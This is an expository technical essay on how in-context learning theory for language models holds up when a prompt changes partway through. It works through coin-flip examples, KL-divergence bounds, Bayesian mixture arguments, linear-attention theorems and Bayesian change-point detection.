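# In-context learning when the prompt changes: drift, conversation and unfamiliar inputs

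## In-context learning and what it means for a prompt to change

In-context learning is a language model's ability to improve at a task using only the material in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues popularized the term in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which presented OpenAI's model GPT-3, and researchers have since developed a mathematical theory of it. Dudley, Bi and colleagues point out in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (2026) that nearly all of this theory assumes a prompt drawn from one task that stays the same throughout. But in ordinary prompts, people change the subject, correct themselves, paste in documents written in another style, and carry on for many turns in which much of the text is the model's own.

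### How a language model uses its prompt

A language model works on tokens, each a word or part of one. Given a string of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes how a model learns to do this from real text. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is one bit if that probability was 1/2 and three bits if it was 1/8. An optimisation procedure repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss.

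Most current models are transformers, neural networks that use a step called attention to draw on earlier text. At each position, the network scores how well every earlier token matches the current one, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and passes on a weighted sum of what it has computed for those tokens (for details, see Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, an earlier draft of the same book). A token a thousand positions back can therefore count as much as the latest one, unless training has led the network to discount it.

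The usual illustration of in-context learning is a translation prompt from the GPT-3 paper, which a University of Edinburgh lecture reproduces. The prompt opens with an instruction to translate English to French, followed by worked examples such as "sea otter" with "loutre de mer". The last line has the word "cheese" and ends with an arrow, and a good next-token predictor gives a high probability to "fromage". Brown and colleagues call this few-shot learning. They typically supplied between 10 and 100 examples, about as many as fitted into GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens. Their term covers both learning a new task from the examples and recognising one from training, and they left open which of these the model does.

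A second way to measure in-context learning doesn't use tasks. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) scores a model on ordinary text by taking its loss at the 500th token minus its loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. A more negative score means more learning. This measure is general, but it can hide the effect of a change in the prompt. If each document changes topic once, at a different position, the loss may jump at each change while the average over documents falls smoothly.

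*The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) defines in-context learning even more broadly, as any use of earlier observations to support later predictions, provided that the model learned to do this by training across many sequences. Conversation clearly fits this definition.

### What it means for a prompt to stay the same

Theorists describe unchanging prompts with a few terms from probability. Write $X_1, X_2, \dots$ for the successive tokens. A sequence is stationary if its statistics are the same wherever in it one looks, so that any short pattern is as probable at position 900 as at the start:

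$$P(X_1=x_1,\dots,X_k=x_k)=P(X_{1+t}=x_1,\dots,X_{k+t}=x_k)\quad\text{for all } k,t.$$

"Stationary" describes a probability law, not any single sequence. Suppose a machine has two coins with different biases. It picks the first coin at random and flips it repeatedly, but before each flip it swaps coins with probability 1/100. Any long run changes visibly many times, but the law is stationary because the first coin is random and a swap is equally likely before every flip. In the in-context learning literature, a "stationary prompt" usually means something stricter, that one rule holds from the first token to the last.

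Training data as a whole never comes from one rule. The standard formal picture, which *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) adopts for simple language models, is a mixture of sources: chance picks one source $c$ for each training sequence, and that source generates the sequence to its end. In symbols,

$$Q(x_{1:n})=\sum_{c} Q(c)\,Q^{(c)}(x_{1:n}),$$

where $x_{1:n}$ stands for the first $n$ tokens. The technical name for such a law is non-ergodic, which means that one sequence, however long, does not reveal the statistics of the whole collection. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, use a bag of biased coins as their smallest example. Take a bag with two, one landing heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Half of all flips in the training data are heads, but hardly any long sequence is half heads. A predictor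 that has learnt everything about the bag still has to find out from the flips in front of it which coin it faces, and that is in-context learning in miniature.

Coin flips of this kind are also exchangeable, meaning that their order does not matter. For every reordering $\pi$ of the positions,

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=P(x_{\pi(1)},\dots,x_{\pi(n)}).$$

In much of the theory, the worked examples in a prompt are also exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) defines a prompt as a list of pairs $(x_i,y_i)$ with $y_i=h(x_i)$ for one unknown function $h$, followed by a new input whose label the model must predict. If the inputs are independent draws, shuffling the pairs loses no information about $h$. Prose is not exchangeable. A list of examples whose rule changes midway is not exchangeable either, because recent pairs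 are better evidence about the next pair than old ones are.

The last term, KL divergence, measures the cost of predicting with the wrong distribution. If $P$ generates the data and a predictor uses $Q$, its average extra log loss is

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. It is also asymmetric, which matters when the rule changes because confidence left over from the old rule can add several times as much loss as ignorance. A predictor that gives even odds on the 90% coin loses 0.53 extra bits per flip. A predictor that has settled on 90% heads, and then meets a coin that lands heads only 10% of the time, loses 2.5.

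### Two meanings of "asymptotic"

Results about in-context learning are often asymptotic, in either of two senses. In the training limit, the model sees more and more sequences until its weights stop improving. In the context limit, the weights are fixed and a single prompt grows without end.

Riechers and colleagues use notation that separates the effect of training from the effect of a longer context. Let $c_\ell$ be the model's average loss at position $\ell$, and $h_\ell$ the lowest average loss any predictor could achieve there. Successful training closes the gap between $c_\ell$ and $h_\ell$ at each position separately. A longer context lowers $h_\ell$ itself, as evidence about the source accumulates.

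The bag of two coins illustrates the difference. Before the first flip, there is no evidence about which coin was drawn, so the best prediction is even odds and the loss is one bit, however long the predictor was trained. After one flip, the best predictor assigns probability 0.82 to the same face coming up again, and its average loss falls to 0.68 bits. With more flips, the loss approaches 0.47 bits, which is due to the randomness of the coin itself. These figures are for a perfectly trained predictor. A model whose training stopped early may have a higher loss at every position, and a longer prompt is not guaranteed to make up the difference.

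The second limit is the main problem for changing prompts. If somebody swaps the coin every fifty flips, a longer prompt adds more swaps but no more evidence about the current coin, so the predictor may have no single state to converge to. Training sequences also have a maximum length, and a prompt that exceeds it is outside the range of the training data, even if its content is ordinary.

### How a prompt can depart from the fixed case

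The translation prompt can go off its single track in several ways, and they call for different tests.

The answers in a prompt might be in French for twenty lines and then switch to German. The position where the rule switches is a change point. In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) call a sequence piecewise stationary if it is made up of stretches that each follow a fixed rule. They chose to study such sequences because documents often switch topic without any signal. Dudley and colleagues study a regression version, in which the labels follow one linear rule up to an unknown position and another after it. Their examples from outside language include a component failure in a control system, a central bank announcement that shifts market volatility, and a policy that alters how a disease spreads.

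Change can also be gradual. Suppose the translations shift from formal French towards slang, a little with every line. There is no single change point, and examples become less useful as they age. In the regression form, the rule changes slightly at every example, which theorists call gradual drift.

A prompt may also contain several tasks in a row, such as translation, then arithmetic, then translation again. Each switch is a sudden change, but unlike with a single change, an earlier task can return, and a predictor that discarded the old examples would have to start over. Tasks can also interfere with each other when their formats are similar. Brown and colleagues wrote that language systems should one day match the human ability to switch between skills, such as doing a sum in the middle of a long dialogue.

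The inputs in a prompt can change while the rule stays the same. If the English words change from animals and groceries to terms of maritime law, the task is still translation into French, and a correct dictionary would work for all of them. Statisticians call this covariate shift. It differs from an unfamiliar task, such as translation into an invented language, where the model never saw the rule in training.

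Finally, the model may have written part of the prompt. During training, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, the model always predicts the next token from the correct preceding tokens, even if it guessed them wrongly. In use, each token it generates becomes part of the context for the next. If a program adds each finished translation to the prompt as a worked example, a wrong translation becomes evidence for the ones that follow. A model that matched the distribution of its training text exactly, and drew tokens with exactly the probabilities it computed, would produce text that followed the same distribution. Real models only approximate that distribution, and developers commonly sharpen the probabilities before drawing a token (by setting a low temperature), which makes the output more predictable than the training text.

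### Changing prompts and unfamiliar prompts

Some of these departures stay within the training distribution, the probability law from which the training sequences came. A prompt is out of distribution if the training distribution would produce it rarely or never. Plenty of training text changes topic, speaker or style partway through, so a prompt that changes in the same way is as much in distribution as one that never changes.

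Genewein and colleagues set out the reason in one line of mathematics. Let $\xi$ be the law of the training sequences and $\rho$ any predictor. On sequences drawn from $\xi$, the expected extra loss of $\rho$ compared with $\xi$ is

$$D(\xi\,\|\,\rho)\ \ge\ 0,$$

and it is zero only if the two are identical. So the best next-token predictor is the training law itself, with whatever changes that law contains. Where training sequences switch rules at unannounced points, the best predictor entertains many hypotheses about when the last switch happened and averages their predictions, each weighted by its probability given the data so far. This is Bayesian model averaging, and nobody has to program it in separately, since lowering the log loss already rewards it.

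Two ideal predictors for the 90% and 10% coins can respond differently to the same swap if their training data differed. The first was trained on sequences that keep one coin throughout. After 100 flips with 90 heads, it assigns odds of $9^{80}$ to 1 to the heads-heavy coin. If the coins are swapped at that moment, it takes roughly another 100 flips for those odds to become even again. The second was trained on the machine that swaps coins with probability 1/100 per flip. The probability it assigns to the current coin never rises much above 99%, and after a long run of heads, three tails in a row lower its probability for the heads-heavy coin to about 10%. Both predictors are optimal for their own training data, but the same prompt is out of distribution only for the first.

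Prompts are harder to predict when they change in a way or at a rate that training did not include. A predictor tuned to one coin swap every hundred flips will do worse than necessary if the swaps come every five flips, or if a third coin appears that was not in training. A prompt that never changes also differs from training, and the predictor will do slightly worse than necessary on it because it keeps reserving probability for a swap.

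Unfamiliar material does not have to make a model fail, either. Olsson and colleagues describe induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. This procedure does not depend on which tokens are involved, so it can work on strings that never appeared in training. It does need the early part of the context to be representative of the later part, so it may work better on a strange but consistent prompt than on a familiar one that changes partway through.

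The formula identifies the best predictor but does not show that any actual network reaches it. According to Genewein and colleagues, a network can do so only if some setting of its weights can represent the best predictor and training finds that setting. Experiments are needed to check whether both conditions hold, even when the prompt changes in exactly the ways it did in training.

### Why conversation raises the question

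A conversation with a chatbot is, for the model, one prompt that keeps growing. Developers who call Anthropic's Claude models from their own programs must by default send the entire history with each request, including earlier replies, according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*. The same page explains how to insert a new system instruction partway through, which is an explicit change of rule. Users constantly make changes without announcing them, by revising a request, adding a condition they had forgotten, or switching to another subject. Meanwhile, the model's own replies make up a growing share of the prompt. Several of the departures above thus happen together, and a test that isolates one of them may miss how they combine.

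It is also hard to tell whether a given conversation falls within the training distribution. Jurafsky and Martin describe three stages of training: next-token prediction on vast amounts of text, next-token prediction on instructions paired with good responses, and a final stage that steers the model towards replies people prefer. The argument from log loss applies to the first two stages, each with its own training distribution. It does not carry over directly to the third, which no longer aims to predict a fixed body of text. A finished chat model may therefore have no single training distribution to compare a prompt with, and people outside the developer seldom know how often, or in what ways, the training conversations changed course.

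The question is therefore how much of a theorem proved for fixed prompts, or of an ability measured on tidy ones, remains when the prompt changes partway through, and how much that depends on whether training contained changes of the same kind and rate. The question is practical as well as theoretical, because models reportedly do worse when an instruction arrives over several turns than when it arrives all at once.

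## Check what results for stationary prompts assume

Theorems about in-context learning on stationary prompts are mostly sound, and several come with experiments that match them closely. Whether a theorem applies to a changing prompt depends on what stays constant within a prompt, which quantity goes to infinity, and which prompts the average covers. The result of Riechers and colleagues is a good place to start because it assumes the least: it holds for any architecture and requires only that the model predict its training text well.

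### The loss at each position

Let $Q$ be the law of the training sequences, each $L$ tokens long, and let $M$ be the model. The probability that $M$ assigns to a sequence is the product of its next-token probabilities, so the log loss is a sum over positions:

$$-\mathbb{E}_Q\log M(X_{1:L})=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}c_\ell,\qquad c_\ell=-\mathbb{E}_Q\log M(X_\ell\mid X_{1:\ell-1}).$$

In any one context, the model's average loss is the entropy of the true next-token distribution, meaning the average loss of someone who knows that distribution, plus the KL divergence from it to the model's prediction. Averaging over contexts gives

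$$c_\ell\ \ge\ h_\ell=-\mathbb{E}_Q\log Q(X_\ell\mid X_{1:\ell-1}).$$

The lowest possible loss at each position is the entropy of the next token given the context. The best predictor, $Q$ itself, reaches this minimum at every position, so a model can match $Q$'s total loss only by doing the same. A perfectly trained model therefore also reaches it at every position, whether or not $Q$ is stationary.

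Stationarity comes in when Riechers and colleagues say that the loss cannot rise with position. They state this without proof, but the proof is one line:

$$h_{\ell+1}=H(X_{\ell+1}\mid X_1,\dots,X_\ell)\le H(X_{\ell+1}\mid X_2,\dots,X_\ell)=H(X_\ell\mid X_1,\dots,X_{\ell-1})=h_\ell.$$

The inequality holds because ignoring the first token cannot, on average, make the next one easier to predict. The equality that follows shifts every position back by one, which is valid only if the distribution is stationary. Suppose the training data is business letters that all have the same printed header. A good model's loss is near zero in the header and jumps where the body starts. This is correct behaviour, but anyone who expected the loss to fall throughout would mistake it for a fault.

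The theorem can still apply when a prompt changes partway through. For example, it covers the machine that swaps its two coins with probability 1/100, because that machine is stationary. Loss falls with position and then levels off somewhat above the 0.47 bits of a single known coin, since the predictor can never be sure which coin is being flipped.

### The bag with many coins

For a more detailed prediction, Riechers and colleagues fill the bag with $N$ coins, where coin $n$ lands heads with probability $n/(N+1)$. As $N$ grows, the best prediction after $k$ heads in $\ell$ flips approaches a simple formula:

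$$Q(\text{heads}\mid k\text{ heads in }\ell\text{ flips})\to\frac{k+1}{\ell+2}.$$

Averaged over the coins, the excess loss above each coin's own entropy is then about $1/(2\ell)$ nats (a nat is 1.44 bits), so doubling the number of flips halves the excess. With only a few coins in the bag, the excess falls exponentially, because the evidence soon rules out all but one. The five-layer transformers trained on sequences of about 100 flips followed the predicted curves closely.

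The $1/(2\ell)$ curve describes the predictor's excess loss as it learns about one coin, which the formula gives as about 1.57 nats in total over the first fifty flips. Suppose somebody replaces the coin with a new one from the bag every fifty flips. Even if they announce each replacement, the predictor accumulates another 1.57 nats on every new coin, so its average excess stays at about 0.03 nats per flip however long the prompt becomes.

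The average over coins also hides large differences between them. If the coin is fair, the loss starts at one bit, rises to 1.10 bits after two flips, is still 1.06 after ten, and keeps falling towards one bit. The predictor starts at even odds, which is correct for this coin, and the first few flips only move its prediction away from them. Context never helps on this coin, even though the bag contains a fair coin and the predictor is optimal for the bag as a whole.

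### When the prompt follows another law

The paper covers in-context learning (ICL) only for prompts from the training law, and its introduction states that "a full account of out-of-distribution ICL is beyond our current scope". An appendix adds that training determines the predictions only on contexts that $Q$ can produce, and that the loss on another law cannot be lower than that law's entropy.

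How far above that entropy the loss lies is easy to work out for a perfectly trained model. Let the prompt come from a law $P$, and split the loss on any sequence in two:

$$-\log Q(x_{1:n})=-\log P(x_{1:n})+\log\frac{P(x_{1:n})}{Q(x_{1:n})}.$$

Averaging over prompts from $P$ gives

$$-\mathbb{E}_P\log Q(X_{1:n})=H(P_n)+D(P_n\,\|\,Q_n),$$

where $P_n$ and $Q_n$ are the two laws restricted to the first $n$ tokens. The entropy term is unavoidable. The divergence is the price of having trained on $Q$, and training did nothing to keep it small, because training minimised an average over $Q$. If $P$ produces something to which $Q$ gives probability zero, the divergence is infinite. A real network never outputs an exact zero, but its prediction in such a place depends on its architecture and the course of its training, about which the theorem is silent.

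One kind of prompt does come with a firm guarantee. Suppose $P$ is one of the sources in the training mixture, with weight $Q(c)$. Since $Q(x)\ge Q(c)\,Q^{(c)}(x)$ for every sequence $x$,

$$D(Q^{(c)}_n\,\|\,Q_n)\ \le\ \log\frac{1}{Q(c)}\quad\text{for every }n.$$

The total excess stays bounded, so the excess per token goes to zero. With $N$ equally likely sources, the excess per token over $n$ tokens is at most $\log(N)/n$. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) reports an error bound of the same form for a mixture of $N$ transformers.

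The guarantee no longer holds if the source changes partway through the prompt. A predictor trained on sequences that each use either the 90% coin or the 10% coin throughout has a total excess loss of at most one bit on any prompt that also keeps to one of those coins. On a prompt of 200 flips with a swap after the hundredth, the formula gives an excess of about 244 bits, which brings the total loss to about 338 bits. Ignoring the context and predicting even odds on every flip would have had a loss of only 200 bits.

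A predictor trained on the machine that swaps coins with probability 1/100 does much better on the same 200 flips. Its training distribution gives probability 1/2 to the right first coin, 1/100 to a swap at the right moment, and $0.99^{198}$ to no swap at the other opportunities. So its excess is at most $1+6.6+2.9=10.5$ bits.

If a model is good but not optimal, its average loss over $Q$ guarantees even less about any particular $P$. A model can have an average excess loss of 0.001 bits per token and still have an excess of ten bits per token on contexts that make up one ten-thousandth of the training distribution. If long documents with three changes of subject are that rare in training, a low average loss is no evidence about them. Equal loss on one source also doesn't imply equal behaviour on others. Riechers and colleagues trained a transformer and a recurrent network, which uses a running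 memory of the text instead of attention, on the same source. The two reached nearly the same loss at every position by different mechanisms, and the paper leaves their behaviour on other sources to future work.

### In-context learning as inference about a shared concept

Older work starts from the same mixture picture but studies prompts made of worked examples. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) assume that each training document has a hidden concept $\theta$. The concept sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a source that moves at random between unseen states and emits a token from each. Biographies, for instance, tend to go from name to nationality to occupation. Given a prompt such as "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was", a model that has inferred the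 concept can supply the next nationality.

Such prompts are already unlike the training text, because biographies rarely jump from a nationality to a new person's name. The theorem allows for this departure and limits its size. Let $\theta^*$ be the concept behind the prompt. For every other concept $\theta$, one worked example of $k$ tokens must carry more evidence than the joins between examples destroy:

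$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^*\,\|\,\theta)\ >\ \epsilon^{\theta}_{\text{start}}+\epsilon^{\theta}_{\text{delim}}.$$

The left side adds up, token by token, how strongly an example favours $\theta^*$ over $\theta$. The right side bounds the misleading evidence from the examples' unnatural starts and the separators between them. If the condition holds, the weight of each wrong concept shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, and in the limit the model's most likely answer is the best possible one. When some concepts are too similar to meet the condition, the remaining error still falls roughly as $1/k$, so longer examples help.

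The theorem also requires the model to fit the training law exactly, $\theta^*$ to be among the training concepts, and every example to come from that same $\theta^*$. Suppose instead that $m$ examples follow concept $a$ and the next $r$ follow concept $b$. Ignoring the joins, the expected log odds of $a$ over $b$ are

$$m\,D(a\,\|\,b)-r\,D(b\,\|\,a)$$

plus a constant from the prior, with the divergences taken per example. The order of the examples has dropped out. As with the swapped coins, the model goes over to $b$ only after enough contrary evidence, here once $r$ exceeds about $m\,D(a\,\|\,b)/D(b\,\|\,a)$. A longer prompt makes the theorem's conclusion stronger when the concept is fixed and makes recovery slower when it changes.

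Xie and colleagues tested the theory on a synthetic dataset called GINC, with five concepts and about ten million training tokens. Accuracy rose with the number and length of examples. A four-layer transformer failed on prompts from five concepts outside the training set, and it learnt nothing in context when trained on only one concept. Reordering four examples changed its accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. The theory's result applies in the limit of infinitely many examples, so it doesn't rule out this effect.

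The same experiments compared a 12-layer transformer with an LSTM (a type of recurrent network), and the results bear on the KL argument. On the version with 50 distinct tokens, the transformer reached a validation loss of 1.33 and the LSTM 1.35, but with 64 examples in the prompt, the transformer answered 81% correctly and the LSTM 96%. These prompts were improbable under the training distribution, and the loss on that distribution was a poor guide to which model would do better on them.

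Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turn the Bayesian account into a curve that one can fit to data. In the simplest version, a task fits the examples with probability $P^+$ each and has prior weight $\rho^+$, while the alternatives have $P^-$ and $\rho^-$. The expected probability of the next correct example after $n$ examples is then

$$p_n=\frac{\rho^+(P^+)^{Kn+1}+\rho^-(P^-)^{Kn+1}}{\rho^+(P^+)^{Kn}+\rho^-(P^-)^{Kn}},$$

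where the fitted number $K$ measures how much the model gets out of each example. To arrive at this, they assume that the examples are independent draws and then treat them as identical. The prompt enters the formula only through the count $n$, so there is nowhere to put a change of task.

They fitted the law to transformers trained on GINC and compared it with three curves that have no Bayesian interpretation. When they fitted the first 5% of each learning curve and tested on the rest, the Bayesian law had the lowest normalised error, 0.049, against 0.062 for a power law. When they fitted whole curves, all four did about equally well, with a logistic curve slightly ahead. I would not take a good fit of this kind as strong evidence that a model weighs evidence like a Bayesian, especially when the evidence in the prompt conflicts. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning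 and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account to large language models, but experiments are needed to test whether those models follow the rules of Bayesian updating.

### Linear attention on regression prompts

The results so far describe an ideal predictor but don't establish whether training finds it. Other theorems analyze training itself, for a model simple enough to solve. This model uses linear attention, which drops the softmax, the step that turns attention scores into weights that add up to one. Its prediction can therefore be written as an explicit function of the prompt.

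*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* studies one such layer. Each training prompt has its own weight vector $w$, drawn from a standard Gaussian. The $N$ inputs are independent Gaussian vectors with covariance $\Lambda$, and the labels are $y_i=\langle w,x_i\rangle$. Training is gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the average loss over infinitely many prompts. From a suitable starting point, it converges to the best setting of the weights. Given $M$ examples and a new input $x_{\text{query}}$, the trained model then predicts

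$$\hat y=x_{\text{query}}^\top\,\Gamma^{-1}\Big(\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}y_i x_i\Big),\qquad \Gamma=\Big(1+\frac1N\Big)\Lambda+\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)}{N}I.$$

The sum in brackets approaches $\Lambda w$ as the prompt grows, and for large $N$ the matrix $\Gamma^{-1}$ is close to $\Lambda^{-1}$, so the product is close to $w$. The error is of order $1/M+1/N^2$. A longer test prompt reduces only the $1/M$ term, because the $1/N^2$ term comes from the finite length of the training prompts.

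The paper shows that the model still works when the weight vector is one that training would hardly ever produce, when the labels are noisy, and even when the true rule is nonlinear, in which case the model approaches the best linear approximation. These results require the pairs in a prompt to be independent draws from one joint distribution. The inputs must also have the same covariance as in training, because $\Gamma$ is stored in the weights, and the model fails under covariate shift.

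The formula also gives the model's response to a change point. Suppose 900 examples follow $w_a$ and the next 100 follow $w_b$. With long prompts, the sum in brackets is close to $\Lambda(0.9\,w_a+0.1\,w_b)$, and the model predicts with that blend. If the thousand pairs were shuffled at random, the blend would be the best linear predictor for the next pair. With the pairs left in order, the current rule is $w_b$, and the blend gives it only a tenth of the weight. The model gives the same answer in both cases because the sum doesn't depend on the order of the pairs. Making the whole prompt ten times longer, with the change at the same relative point, doesn't change the blend.

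"Trained to convergence" is a strong condition. Mainali and Teixeira (2025), in *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers*, solved the course of training for a similar model, assuming that inputs and tasks share the same principal directions. The time the model takes to learn a direction is inversely proportional to the square of the input variance along it, so a direction with a tenth of the variance takes roughly a hundred times as long. The loss plateaus and then drops suddenly as the model learns each direction. A model whose training stops on a plateau can appear to have converged while it still ignores some of its inputs. Even after convergence, some loss remains because the prompt is finite. With ten directions of equal variance and 100 examples, the remaining loss is, by their formula, about a tenth of the untrained model's loss.

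Real training also has a limited supply of prompts and of distinct tasks. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, account for both by letting four quantities grow together. With $d$ the dimension of the inputs, the context length $\ell$ and the number of distinct training tasks $k$ grow in proportion to $d$, and the number of training prompts $n$ grows in proportion to $d^2$:

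$$\frac{\ell}{d}\to\alpha,\qquad \frac{k}{d}\to\kappa,\qquad \frac{n}{d^2}\to\tau.$$

Parts of the derivation are heuristic, but simulations with $d=100$ agree with it. In the limit of long contexts and many training prompts, the behaviour changes sharply at $\kappa=1$, where the number of distinct training tasks equals the input dimension. Below that point, the model does better on the tasks it trained on than on new ones, and above it the gap vanishes. So at $d=100$, a model would need to train on more than about a hundred different tasks for its in-context learning to carry over fully to new ones.

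Lu and colleagues also found that a longer context does not always reduce the error, even when the task vector stays fixed within each context. For some combinations of task diversity and noise, the error is lowest at a finite context length and then rises. With few distinct tasks and no regularisation (a penalty on large weights), the error grows without bound as the context lengthens, which they attribute to the missing penalty. In their setting, training and test prompts have the same length, so these results do not show how a trained model's error changes as its prompt gets longer.

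### Next-token training on a linear system

In the regression theorems, the model learns only to predict the last label in a list, whereas a language model predicts every token from the ones before it. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) proposed that next-token training leads a transformer to perform mesa-optimization, which means running its own learning algorithm inside each forward pass, in this case fitting a small model to the prompt by gradient descent.

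Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, proved a version of the hypothesis for one layer of linear attention. A sequence starts from a random vector $x_1$ and continues by the rule

$$x_{t+1}=Wx_t,$$

without noise. The matrix $W$ is drawn afresh for each sequence and stays fixed within it. It is diagonal, with entries of absolute value one, so it can rotate or flip the sign of each coordinate but never changes its size. Under a symmetry condition on $x_1$ and a special starting point for the weights, gradient flow converges to a model that does exactly one step of gradient descent. It begins from $W=0$, takes one step towards the least-squares fit of the transitions in the prompt, and applies the estimate to the current vector.

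One step is often not enough. Zheng and colleagues show that if $x_1$ is Gaussian, each coordinate of the prediction is on average one fifth of the correct value, at any test length, even after training on very long sequences. This happens because training fixes a single step size for all sequences. In a regression prompt, every input is a new draw, so the average size of the inputs settles to a value that the weights can store. Here, every vector is a rotation of the first, so a sequence that starts small stays small. For a Gaussian start with variance $\sigma^2$, training settles on a step proportional to $1/(5\sigma^2)$. Each predicted coordinate is then the correct value multiplied by about $x_{1j}^2/(5\sigma^2)$, which averages 1/5.

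The model does recover the rule when $x_1$ has a single nonzero coordinate of known size, and the paper gives an exact condition for success that most common distributions do not meet. Simulations in five dimensions with sequences of 100 steps confirmed both outcomes. The negative result applies to one linear layer, and according to the paper, deeper models should do better. It is still a useful warning, because a longer prompt fails to bring the prediction to the right answer even though the rule never changes, there is no noise, and the test data follow the training distribution.

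If $W$ changed partway through the prompt, the fault already seen in regression would also appear. The least-squares step weights all transitions equally, so its estimate would blend the old and new matrices in proportion to how long each had lasted.

### The assumptions side by side

For each result, the table lists what must stay fixed, the limit the conclusion relies on, and the departures from these assumptions under which the theorem no longer holds. Where a paper does not address a departure, the entry follows from the paper's formulas or stated setup.

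| Result | What is held fixed | Limit taken | Departure that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riechers and colleagues: loss at each position equals the next-token entropy, and does not rise with position | The prompt follows the training law; for the second part, that law is also stationary | Perfect training, at any position | A prompt from another law, including changes of a kind or rate that training lacked |
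| Xie and colleagues: the most likely answer becomes the best possible one | One concept per prompt, present in training | Exact fit to the training law, then infinitely many examples | A new concept partway through; a concept absent from training |
| Arora and colleagues: a formula for accuracy against number of examples | One task, with interchangeable examples | None; the formula assumes an ideal Bayesian learner | Any change of task, since only the number of examples enters |
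| *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*: error close to that of the best linear predictor | One joint law of inputs and labels per prompt; the training covariance of the inputs | Infinitely many training prompts and full convergence, then long training and test prompts | A switch or drift of the weight vector; covariate shift |
| Mainali and Teixeira: the exact course of training | One linear map per prompt, with principal directions shared by inputs and tasks | Very small training steps and long prompts | A change of map within the prompt; tasks with other principal directions |
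| Lu and colleagues: exact error curves and a threshold in task diversity | One task vector per prompt; equal training and test lengths | Dimension, context length, number of tasks and number of training prompts grow together | A change of task vector; a test prompt of another length |
| Zheng and colleagues: the model takes one gradient step on the prompt | One transition matrix per sequence, without noise | Infinitely many training sequences and full convergence | A change of matrix; for correct predictions, even a Gaussian starting vector |

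## Test a sudden change against the best possible predictor

A coin lands heads with probability 0.8 for 50 flips and with probability 0.2 from then on. Suppose the flips come out exactly as expected, with 40 heads before the switch and two in the ten flips after it. A predictor that counts every flip, using the formula $(k+1)/(\ell+2)$ for a coin of unknown bias, now gives heads a probability of $43/62\approx0.69$. A predictor that counts only the last ten flips gives $3/12=0.25$. Writing each coin as its probability of heads, their excess losses on the next flip are

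$$D(0.2\,\|\,0.69)\approx0.52\ \text{nats},\qquad D(0.2\,\|\,0.25)\approx0.007\ \text{nats}.$$

This comparison favors the short window because its length happens to equal the time since the switch and its ten flips contain exactly two heads. Averaged over random flips, a ten-flip window has an excess of about 0.036 nats, and it never gets below that, even on a coin that stays the same. Counting every flip of a steady coin gives an excess of only about 0.01 nats after 50 flips, and the excess keeps shrinking.

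To judge how well a model copes with a sudden change, we need to know the lowest loss any predictor could achieve without advance notice of the change. For simple random sources, we can calculate that loss and compare a trained network's loss with it at every position.

### The ideal predictor

The ideal predictor keeps a probability for every possible change point, makes a prediction under each, and averages the predictions. Take a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The probability of one particular sequence with $h$ heads and $t$ tails is then

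$$\frac{h!\,t!}{(h+t+1)!}.$$

If the coin changed after flip $k$, the probability of the whole sequence is the product of two such terms, one for the flips up to $k$ and one for the rest. Only the later flips then help predict the next one. The table applies this to the 60 flips above, assuming the heads are evenly spaced within each stretch.

| Candidate | Heads before the change | Heads after it | Evidence relative to no change | Probability of heads next |
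|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 42 of 60 | – | 1 | 0.69 |
| After flip 45 | 36 of 45 | 6 of 15 | 17 | 0.41 |
| After flip 50 | 40 of 50 | 2 of 10 | 218 | 0.25 |
| After flip 55 | 41 of 55 | 1 of 5 | 8 | 0.29 |

The ideal predictor also takes into account how rare changes are. If the coin changes with probability 1/100 per flip, each candidate with a single change starts at odds of 1 to 99 against no change, and the observed flips raise the odds for a change after flip 50 to about 2 to 1. Nearby change points add to this, and over all 59 single-change candidates the odds are roughly 7 to 1 that the coin has changed. The averaged prediction is about 0.35, with an excess loss of 0.05 nats. Ten flips are too few for certainty, so an excess loss of this size at that point would not indicate a flaw in the model.

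Not knowing the change point adds little to the total loss over a whole sequence. The bound of $\log(1/Q(c))$ for a mixture of sources also applies here, with each way of dividing the sequence into segments taking the place of a source. For a sequence of 100 flips with one switch in the middle, the ideal predictor loses at most 5.6 nats more than a predictor that restarts its count at the right flip. A predictor that counts all the flips loses about 19 nats in the 50 flips after the switch.

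Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, gave an efficient algorithm for this kind of averaging, with any number of changes. It tracks the run length $r$, the number of observations since the last change. Let $w_{t-1}(r)$ be the weight of run length $r$ before observation $t$, let $\pi_t(r)$ be the probability that a predictor using only the last $r$ observations gives to what actually comes next, and let $H$ be the chance of a change at each step. The update is

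$$w_t(r+1)=w_{t-1}(r)\,\pi_t(r)\,(1-H),\qquad w_t(0)=H\sum_r w_{t-1}(r)\,\pi_t(r).$$

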